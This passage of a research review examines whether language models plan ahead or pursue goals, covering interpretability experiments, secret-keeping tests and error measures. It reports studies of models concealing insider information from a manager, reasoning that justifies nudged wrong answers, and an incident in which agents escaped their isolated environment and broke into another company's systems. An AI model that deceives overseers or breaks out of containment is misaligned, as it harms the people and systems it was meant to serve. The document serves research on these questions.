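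All the models usually got "a" right. The two smallest never produced "an", the middle two sometimes did, and the largest did in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that favoured "an".

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether these features affected the choice between "a" and "an". When a model had chosen correctly, they set the features for the planned noun to zero. This made "an" less likely but had almost no effect on "a". When a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five. This made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that those models have the same mechanism in a weaker form. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

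These results suggest that the models use "a" by default and that the planned noun matters mainly when it has to override that default. The models can produce "a doctor" from a learned regularity alone, but they depend on a representation of the upcoming noun to produce "an accountant", so both accounts of coherence describe part of what happens.

The "accountant" feature might instead raise the probability of "an" directly, as a side effect of how the network encodes words. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, including those for choosing the article.

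The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, so that writing "an" is just the start of writing the noun. Hanna and Ameisen test this with a different task. The prompt describes five dogs, four of which leave, and the model has to continue with "there is 1" instead of "there are 1". "Is 1 dog left" is a much less plausible unit, but features for the number still influenced the verb. The smaller models often wrote "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but lacked the ability to use its result one word early.

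But the mechanism is not general. On a Spanish version of the article task, with "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. On a small set of Chinese sentences, where the noun determines which measure word comes before it, swapping the noun features produced the expected measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the best case. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the common cases that most reduce the training loss.

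The goal account also predicts that a model will find another way to reach its goal when the usual way is blocked. This experiment was not designed to test that, but one check comes close. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun next in 30–40% of cases, even though the result was ungrammatical. A model that was good at finding another way might have written "a qualified accountant" instead, but the check would count that as a failure because it looks only at the next word.

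### Rhymes in open models

An article comes only one word before its noun, but the last word of a couplet's second line may be eight tokens away when the line begins, so a model has more room to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly with little sign of planning.

The 14-billion-parameter model came close to improvising the rhyme in the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It began the second line before selecting a rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line end became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which supplied the "-ayed" sound. The model then produced a word that fit. Activating the same features earlier made the models rhyme about two words early.

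Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the larger models, the second line used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features met the forward condition. The words in the middle of the line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

But the words that steering changed did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model complete each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about as often from the original line as from the steered one.

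The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", a few tokens before writing it. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes added a suitable phrase. "She saw a cat" became "She saw a cat in the night", and steering toward "dream" produced "a recurring dream". Even in the best case, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to fit it.

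Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 versions of open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on ten rhyme families. In most models, steering at one position made the model produce the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

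In one example from Maar and colleagues, the first line is about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards a rhyme in "-ain", the line ended in "sun and rain" instead. The words before the rhyme had changed too, to "sun and", which leads more naturally to "rain" than to "trick". In four couplets of this kind, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect at the point where the steered and unsteered lines diverged.

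To test for preparation on a larger scale, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the prompt doesn't show which rhyme is needed, so if the model still tends to write a word with the right sound, the rest of the second line must have set up the rhyme. All the models wrote a word with the right sound more often than chance, and lines produced under steering set up their new rhymes about as reliably as ordinary lines did.

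Ma and Rui tested which position in the text holds the rhyme information that the model uses. They compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could decode the coming rhyme word at the line break in the largest model of each family and in every Gemma-3 model. Patching gave a very different result. The table shows how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the states in all layers at one position with those from that prompt.

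| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced the state in a single layer, the rate there peaked at 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.78. The interval is wide because they used only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Still, the whole interval is far above zero, and no other model had a rate close to Gemma-3-27B's.

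In Gemma-3-27B, the last word before the line break stops having much effect on the rhyme around layer 30, where the line break begins to have one. Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only the route through these heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. The other models also encode the rhyme at the line break but use the information at the last word to produce it, a difference that a probe alone would not have shown.

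### Why the papers disagree

The studies differ in which models they tested, but also in what they did to them and what they counted as planning.

| Study | What it changed | What counted as evidence of planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for a word, at the line break | A new last word and a new line leading to it | Found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a few examples |
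| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | A new rhyme and a line that makes it easier to reach | New rhymes in larger models, no clear preparation |
| Maar and colleagues | A vector for the rhyme, at the last word or line break | A new rhyme and a line that leads to it better than chance | Found in all 23 models |
| Ma and Rui | The whole hidden state, at each position separately | A new rhyme after a change at the line break | Only in Gemma-3-27B |

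Much of the disagreement comes from where the model's state is changed. Replacing the state for "fright" with the one for "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. A model that wrote its line without planning and looked back for a rhyme only at the end would also rhyme with "fear". Changing the rhyme by intervening at that word is therefore weak evidence of planning, and Maar and colleagues' case for planning in small models has to rest on how the rest of the line changed.

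The two papers largely agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering at that position worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. However, Gemma-3-27B also uses the last word for rhyme information. When Maar and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the line break, it could still plan its rhymes fairly well, and it lost most of this ability only when they blocked both positions.

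The definitions of planning also differ. A representation of "-ain" at the end of the first line describes a sound the model has just read, and that sound also limits what can come later. A representation of "rabbit" is better evidence of planning because the word has not appeared in the text. Maar and colleagues count a representation of the rhyme as a plan if it shapes the coming line. They had less success with individual words. When they tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. They suspect that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

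Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their result meets the forward condition but does not test the backward one. Gemma-3-27B could be storing the rhyme sound at the line break and still choosing the word only when it reaches the end of the line. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test makes this less likely, since the model's lines did lead toward their rhymes.

The results also depend on the intervention's method, strength and completeness. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the old rhyme features by −3 and the new ones by 7, values they found by trial and error. Their automatic search for rhyme features missed some, so part of the old rhyme probably remained. Maar and colleagues instead used a vector that captured the whole average difference between two rhymes. At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, steering produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in the best layers, while patching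 at the same position did so 63% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen also left the steering on while they tested whether the new line made the new rhyme easier. If steering alone largely determines the last word, the rest of the line can make less difference. Maar and colleagues turned it off and removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive. But any result above chance passes their test, so a line that favors the rhyme only slightly is enough. Together, the results suggest that the coming rhyme slightly influences the line in many open models. Good evidence that a model chooses a particular word and builds the line around it is limited to Claude 3.5 Haiku and some short phrases.

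### Does tuning create planning?

Preference training scores complete responses, so planning might begin with tuning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B.

They count a feature as planning for a future token if it makes that token more likely and if suppressing it has three effects: the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the future token disappears from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the future token, they call the behaviour improvisation. They exclude cases where the future token is already in the prompt or where suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

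On the carrot couplet, the tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the criteria for planning. The features for "habit" began to affect the output only at the last word, so the model improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have planned one.

Nainani and colleagues then selected 60 short Python programming problems that the tuned model could solve. Their method classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and gave no clear result for the other 36. One of the planned problems was to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which has index 1 because Python counts from zero. Features for that "1" were active when the model wrote the comma after the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of adding a sorting rule, and the program failed its tests.

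The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have landed in the planned group only about 1% of the time. But the researchers chose problems that the tuned model had solved, which makes the comparison unfair to the base model, since it could only do as well or worse. The planned problems may also have been harder.

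When the base model failed, it had often planned too, but badly. One problem asked for the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Both models had features for the "2" in this formula, but the base model also had features for a minus sign, which belonged to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. On another problem, the tuned model planned to sort a list of digits, while the base model planned to use Python's "max" function, which didn't solve the problem. They conclude that tuning helps the model pick the right target, refining its planning rather than creating it.

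That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has two problems. The sparse autoencoders they used to find features were trained on the base model, so they would tend to miss any features that tuning created. Some of the features may also not be plans. In the tetrahedral problem, the earliest "planning" feature for the "2" appears at the word "find", in the first layer. That word seems to come before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers, and a Transformer's state can't contain information from later in the text. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but at that point it can't have represented part of the formula. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features meet their criteria while mostly promoting unrelated words.

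Other comparisons count against the idea that planning starts with tuning. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better than their tuned versions at choosing "an". The tuned models did much better at choosing "is", although the base models could do the arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and tuning puts more weight on mathematics.

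Maar and colleagues found that tuned models generally scored higher on their measures of planning, and they suggest that tuning may strengthen planning. But tuned models also rhymed better, and planning scores rose with rhyming ability, so the results don't show whether tuning improved planning specifically or couplet writing in general. Planning in base models also fits Blondel and colleagues' theory, since a perfect next-token predictor already makes choices that reflect what comes later.

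None of these comparisons isolates outcome-based reinforcement learning, where the effect might be larger. Hanna and Ameisen note that teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" during pretraining even when the model would have written "a", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that training a model on its own output, where it does have to continue from its mistakes, may put more pressure on it to plan.

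### How far ahead?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the model's internal activity is related to what it will write. They compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes and calculated the mutual information between the codes for the text so far and those for later stretches:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

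This is zero if knowing one code doesn't help you predict the other. It is one bit if each code has two equally common values and the codes always match.

The states before the output carried information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required it, as some path-finding problems do, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. Multi-token prediction only modestly extended how far ahead this information reached. The states also retained information about correct continuations that the model didn't use, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

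Ma and Rui found a similar pattern when they used probes on ordinary text. The probes' accuracy on passages from a general collection fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They did far better on couplets, where the rhyme word was also about eight tokens away. Models therefore seem to carry information about distant words mainly when the form of the text requires it.

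Mutual information has the same weakness as a probe. A model that counted up in twos from a number in the prompt would have early states closely related to its later ones, even without planning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use their figures only to compare conditions, not as a direct measure of planning. Their method also averages over many texts, so it can't identify a plan in any particular one.

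The interventions provide good evidence of planning for single words, over distances from one token to a short line. A coherent essay or a correct solution requires much more than that. Maar and colleagues steered answers to questions, for example from "an eye" to "a heart", and the article changed to match in all 23 models. But these answers were only one or two words long, and the article was the only text that prepared for them.

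Maar and colleagues found slightly stronger evidence of planning with a question about how many keys were left, where the answer began "Now there". Steering Gemma-3-27B from "3" towards "1" changed both the verb and the number in about 9% of cases, and on one prompt it changed the number 58% of the time. When the researchers inserted "is" into the text instead, the model never went on to write "1". The steering had therefore affected the number directly, rather than through the new verb. This is evidence that the model can represent an answer before it writes the verb that agrees with it, but only one word before, and the steering usually failed.

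Maar and colleagues also cite work by Turpin and colleagues, in which models wrote reasoning to justify a wrong answer that the researchers had nudged them towards. They regard this as planning, because the answer must have influenced the model before it wrote the reasoning. That is partly reasonable, but when the prompt contains the suggested answer, the model can refer back to it at every step and doesn't need to represent an answer that is not yet in the text.

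None of these experiments looked for an outcome that a model pursues across a whole task, such as getting a program to pass its tests. Researchers can trace back from a rhyme because it is a specific word, but a hidden aim may never appear as a single word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation, and tracing which representations led to it. They could not try this on difficult planning tasks because the Qwen-3 models they studied performed too poorly on them.

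Outside researchers can't patch or steer the hidden states of the most capable models because they lack access to those states. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its study of latent planning, with written reasoning switched off so that the model has to solve each problem without intermediate steps. This test can show whether the model succeeds, but not how it does so.

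## Tests on behaviour: does the model hold to an answer or a goal?

Researchers who can't examine a model's hidden states can still run it many times and compare the results. These tests give only indirect evidence about mechanism, because a table of ready-made replies could pass any of them, but they can rule out particular explanations. If a model replies that it has chosen a number and its answers show that it hasn't, such a choice can't explain why its later answers are coherent.

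### A secret the model has not written down

The simplest test is to ask the model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, then regenerate its final reveal and see whether the object changes. Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed the test, don't measure how often the object changes, but later studies have run similar tests with hidden numbers and words.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. A fixed reply confirmed that the model had done so, and then came a single question, such as whether the number was 4. They asked about each number in 200 separate conversations. For a model that has settled on a number and answers honestly,

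P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Whatever number the model has settled on, exactly one of the ten questions would get a yes, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1, even if the model favours some numbers over others.

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, which means they answered no almost every time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' answers reflected how likely a guess was to be right, and any single guess is usually wrong. Three models came close to 1, but at least one of them did so by coincidence. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. If it had really chosen a number, the total would have been 1 each time.

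A total of 1 would not prove that the model had chosen a number, either. At a temperature of 0.1, the same GPT-4o said yes to 7 about 90% of the time and rarely to any other number, for a total of 0.99. It could do that without having chosen, because people asked for a number often say 7.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why the model's choice can't differ between conversations in this set-up. A language model's internal state depends only on the text so far. If a hundred conversations contain the same instruction and the same reply, "DONE", the model is in the same state in all of them. That state can't encode a 3 in one conversation and a 7 in another. Any difference between the later answers must arise when the decoding rule draws them.

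The model could still secretly choose the same number every time. To check, Shkolnikov gave two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. Their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt named option 8 as the secret choice, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%. When a model drew an option at random and the program put that option into the conversation, the model kept to it about 99% of the time. So these models could reliably keep a choice once it was in the text.

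This also changes how to interpret studies that interrupt a game to ask the model for its secret. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) does this in twenty questions, with a special user who is allowed to ask for the word partway through. According to Shkolnikov, the answers in such experiments drift from one interruption to the next, and the researchers interpret this as a changing belief. When he repeated the procedure, the answers drifted if the model had only been told to choose, but there was almost no drift once the text contained a choice. The simpler explanation is that the model had no belief to change and produced a new answer at each interruption.

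### When the interface deletes the choice

Reasoning models can write down a choice in their private reasoning, but ordinary chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the reasoning is kept. In one task, the model hosts a game of hangman and has to choose a word. In a second task, it plays a patient with a hidden illness, and a medical student asks about symptoms.

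After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness, using five candidates that all fitted the earlier answers. The model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the other four. These are the pass rates over 50 games each:

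| | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, short private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Illness, conversation only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Illness, reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Illness, short private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

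To provide the private notes, a program had the model rewrite a brief memo on every turn and added it to the next prompt. Qwen3 32B's low scores as a patient may have little to do with memory, since without notes it tended to reveal the illness, which counts as a failure. Memory systems that only retrieve earlier parts of the conversation did not help with hangman, scoring between 0% and 14%. Baldelli and colleagues also document the failure in the late-2025 commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

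There is a proof that no model restricted to the public conversation can keep a secret consistently. Suppose that in a game of Hangman the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses K. A host who chose "lake" has to fill in the third letter, and a host who chose "cave" has to say there is no K. The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model gives the same probabilities to its possible replies and can't reliably be right in both.

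The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. A model that always chose "lake" would keep to it perfectly using only the conversation, and the player would still have to guess. The proof rules out only a secret that varies between games with identical transcripts, which is the same limit Shkolnikov describes.

Models can contradict themselves for reasons other than having no secret answer in mind. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or longer than a guitar. After each answer, a program checked whether any of 60 objects still fitted everything the model had said. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 consistently in 13.5% of games. GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 questions on average and never reached 250.

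They conclude that the main problem is keeping a hidden object in mind, but one of their own checks weakens this conclusion. When they told GPT-4o which object to use at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it had nothing left to remember, yet it finished 27.5% of games and contradicted itself in the rest. Naming the object helped somewhat, but most of the failures must have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

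The third test is a version of a magician's trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, repeat them, move some around, set one aside and discard others. The last number left should equal the one set aside, whatever the starting numbers. Most models without written reasoning got this right less than 6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 97%, because they could write the numbers down in their reasoning. However, about two-thirds of o4-mini's correct answers involved the number 7, and a model that answers 7 for both numbers passes without following the steps.

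### Committing only when it matters

The best objection to all these tests is that a model may commit only when it has to. In twenty questions, the host doesn't need to have chosen an object until the reveal. Until then, the answers only have to fit at least one object, and a model could aim for that without choosing one. If it succeeds for all twenty questions, the player can't distinguish it from a host that chose an object at the start.

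*Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives some evidence, in another setting, about when a model settles on an answer. The study gave models two documents that supported different answers and looked for a direction in the hidden states that predicts which document the model will follow. In a Qwen model, the direction identified the document almost perfectly, even when the order of the documents was swapped. The signal was this clear only while the model was forming its answer, and was much weaker at the end of the prompt and the start of the response. Gemma also showed a clear signal during the answer. The weaker early readings don't prove that the model was still undecided, since the method could miss a decision represented in another form.

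Late commitment limits what the goal account can explain. When an answer seems planned from the start, the model may have produced each part to fit the parts before it. But the tests concern arbitrary choices, which there is no reason to make early. Researchers have found some latent planning in rhyme, where the line has to lead up to the rhyming word. The tests also don't show whether a model can pursue an outcome stated in its prompt, which stays in its context throughout the task.

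### Rare answers and altered tasks

A model that aims at the correct answer should still aim at it when the answer is unlikely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), partly with a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The decoding rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

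In a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But o1 still did better when the answer or the task was common than when it was rare, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in the common cases.

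These results don't rule out the goal account because, as with other frequency effects, a habit of writing probable words can outweigh an aim without replacing it. A system that keeps working until it has an answer should reason longer on rare material, but so should a system whose training data paired hard problems with longer solutions.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University controlled the training data more strictly by training small models from scratch on puzzles that involve transforming strings of letters. They then tested the models on puzzles with a different combination of steps, length or prompt format. Accuracy fell sharply as the test puzzles became less like the training data, and the models sometimes wrote plausible steps that led to a wrong answer.

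This is what the pattern account predicts, and the researchers knew exactly what the models had been trained on. But the models were tiny by current standards and trained only on these puzzles. A model trained on one narrow family of examples has little else to draw on when the problem changes, so the result doesn't transfer easily to a model trained on trillions of tokens. Frontier models are also hard to test this way, because nobody outside the developer can be sure that a problem wasn't in the training data.

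Under the goal account, a model can do worse on unfamiliar material and still pursue the same goal, so accuracy alone can't show whether the account is right. Recording what the model does after its usual method fails would help. It would be evidence for the goal account if the model notices that its decoded message is wrong and tries another method, and evidence against it if the model stops at a fluent sentence that the cipher doesn't support.

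### Plans that change along the way

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, ask how long a model's plans last. They start from the result of Blondel and colleagues that a perfect next-token predictor already takes whole continuations into account, and ask why real models nevertheless seem to look only a short way ahead. Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. If s is a whole response and I is the text so far,

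P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

P(s) is the probability the model gives the response in general, and P(I | s) is how well the response fits this particular text. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from text the model would write, so at first the model is less certain which responses fit, and P(s) has more influence. As the model adds its own text, it becomes more certain and the plan shifts. A plan formed at the start would then poorly predict what the model writes later, even if the model followed some plan at every point.

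In the first experiment, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B each produced 69 sequences of 60 random guesses at the heights of people in Britain. Each sequence had a different first number, and the models used greedy decoding. The researchers predicted later numbers from the model's hidden state at earlier points. The predictions were much worse for numbers further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens they improved as the sequence went on. Late in the sequence, the hidden state accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later numbers and close to 100% in Qwen's.

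Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming stable, but repetition could produce the same figures. Greedy decoding tends to fall into loops, and once a list of numbers repeats, the current number is enough to predict the next few. Predictability is also an odd sign of planning in this task, because the prompt asked for guesses about randomly chosen people, and the better a model does that, the less its next guess should depend on its earlier ones. With only 69 sequences and several thousand numbers in each hidden state, a statistical model can also fit well by chance, although Yan and colleagues used a method that limits this.

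In the second experiment, each model's output could be compared with a correct answer. Each model received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a known average and continued the list with 64 more. It then received only its own 64 numbers and continued again. Each model did this 100 times for each of seven averages. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number after the real samples averaged −1.9, and its first number after its own samples averaged 9.4.

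The theory predicts this improvement, but it appeared clearly in only one model. Llama's first number differed significantly between the two conditions for five of the seven averages, and for two of those, 30 and −30, it was further from the true average after the model's own samples. Qwen showed no significant difference for any average. Later numbers tended to return to the true average, which is consistent with a model correcting its early mistakes, but the model could also be gradually picking up the average from the list. Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether ordinary prose follows the same pattern.

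If it does, the start of an answer would be its least reliable part. Long-range plans inside models would also be harder to find, because a probe that fails to predict the end of an answer from its beginning might be reading a real plan that the model later replaced.

### Ability and aim

A model that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability or may not be using the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They test models in a simulated world of blocks, on tasks that require gathering information, thinking hard or carrying out a plan. They measure how well a model does on each subtask and use this to estimate how well it could do on the whole task. For example, suppose random choices would give a tower 10 centimetres high and the estimate for the model is 20. If the model builds a tower of 17 centimetres,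 it has achieved 70% of the possible improvement over random choices.

Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of their estimated ability. Encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The shortfall differed from overall performance and was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that it is a property of the model rather than of one task. But the estimates may be too high, because combining subtasks takes skill of its own. A model that measures and stacks blocks well separately may still lose track when it has to do both. The prompt also states the goal, so a model could score well by imitating how diligent people carry out instructions.

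Shkolnikov tests whether a stated aim explains a model's choices. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader that receives a secret tip about a merger, trades on it and later has to report whether it had inside information. He measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before sampling, so the results don't depend on which answer was sampled. He varied whether the prompt included an instruction to maximise quarterly returns, and whether concealing the tip protected the profits or forfeited them.

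If the models were using that aim to choose their answers, the instruction should have increased concealment when concealment paid and reduced it when it cost money. But on positively worded questions, it increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 percentage points respectively in Gemma and by 9 and 4 points in Qwen. This suggests that the models treated a profit-seeking trader as a type of character who hides things, and imitated that character without calculating what would pay. The evidence is tentative because separate checks suggested that the models had not properly understood which answer paid, and a model can't choose answers that serve an aim if it misunderstands their consequences.

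The models did respond to what the listener knew. With no money at stake, they favoured concealment more when Alpha's manager was unaware of the tip than when she already knew, by 33 points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen, which suggests a choice made for its effect on her. But the difference was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, and only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones. A firm aim to keep the tip from her should not depend so heavily on wording.

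These models were also much better at following a described strategy than at adopting one because it served the aim they were given. Concealment was 48 points higher in Gemma and 24 points higher in Qwen when the prompt included an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis than when it supplied only an aim and circumstances that made concealment useful. The gap remained when the models could reason first.

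More capable agents sometimes find their own means of reaching a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov points out that the prompt supplied the objective, and that the surrounding software kept calling the models and returning the results until a stopping condition was met. He concludes that the incident is strong evidence of capability but not of malicious or deceptive agency.

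That is a reasonable conclusion about where the objective came from, but the goal account applies whether an aim comes from training or from a prompt, as long as a representation of the aim selects the steps. The account predicts that agents will work around barriers, and this behaviour is harder to attribute to familiar sequences of commands than a routine bug fix is. The incident includes no comparison, so researchers would need to change the objective, keep the barriers and the software the same, and see whether the agents took a different route.

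### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Repeating a task many times shows whether a model's mistakes have a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

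For a multiple-choice question, one way to measure error is the Brier score. Write the correct answer as y, with a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and write the model's answer f in the same way. With f̄ for the average of the model's answers,

average of Σ (y − f)² = Σ (y − f̄)² + average of Σ (f − f̄)²

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. A model that always answers B has an error of 1 on option A and 1 on option B, for a total of 2.0. Each of its answers is the same as its average answer, so the variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

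Suppose the model answers A four times in ten and B, C and D twice each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared frequencies, 1 − (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.72. Their sum is 1.2. Calculating the error directly gives the same total, because six answers in ten are wrong and each wrong answer has an error of 2. The error-incoherence is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6.

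Two more cases show how the measure behaves at the extremes:

| Answers over many samples | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| A 40%, the others 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The model in the last row is right nine times in ten, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its rare mistakes depart from its usual answer. The measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many it makes. Two models could both be 90% accurate over ten questions, but one that always fails the same question would have an error-incoherence of 0, while one that fails each question one time in ten would have an error-incoherence of 0.9.

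### What repeated runs found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions (GPQA and MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to matters such as being shut down. For GPQA and MMLU, they took 30 samples per question, three with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variation comes from the prompt and some from sampling.

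For the commercial models, the main multiple-choice results come from a version of the test in which the model gives a probability for each option. The model can therefore give an uncertain answer without its answer varying between runs. A model that wrote 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% every time would have the same bias as the third row of the table and no variance. The researchers also tried different formulas for the error, including one based on KL divergence that they use for most of their figures, and got similar results.

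Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the coding task, for every model and kind of task. Harder questions tend to get longer responses, which could explain the trend by itself. The researchers therefore split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer responses had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

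That rules out the difficulty of the question as the only cause of the variation, but it doesn't show that length causes it. A model may write more when it has taken a wrong turn or can't choose between two answers. The effect of raising the reasoning budget supports this reading. When models could think for longer on every question, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for all models except Sonnet 4.

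Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models still had lower bias and variance on these questions, but bias fell faster. For example, if squared bias drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, total error falls by two-thirds while error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

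Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 sets of o4-mini's answer probabilities on GPQA. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged and bias stayed the same. In the example with an error of 1.2, averaging eight answers would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.16. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for an agent, because the agent can't reset the world and try the same action again.

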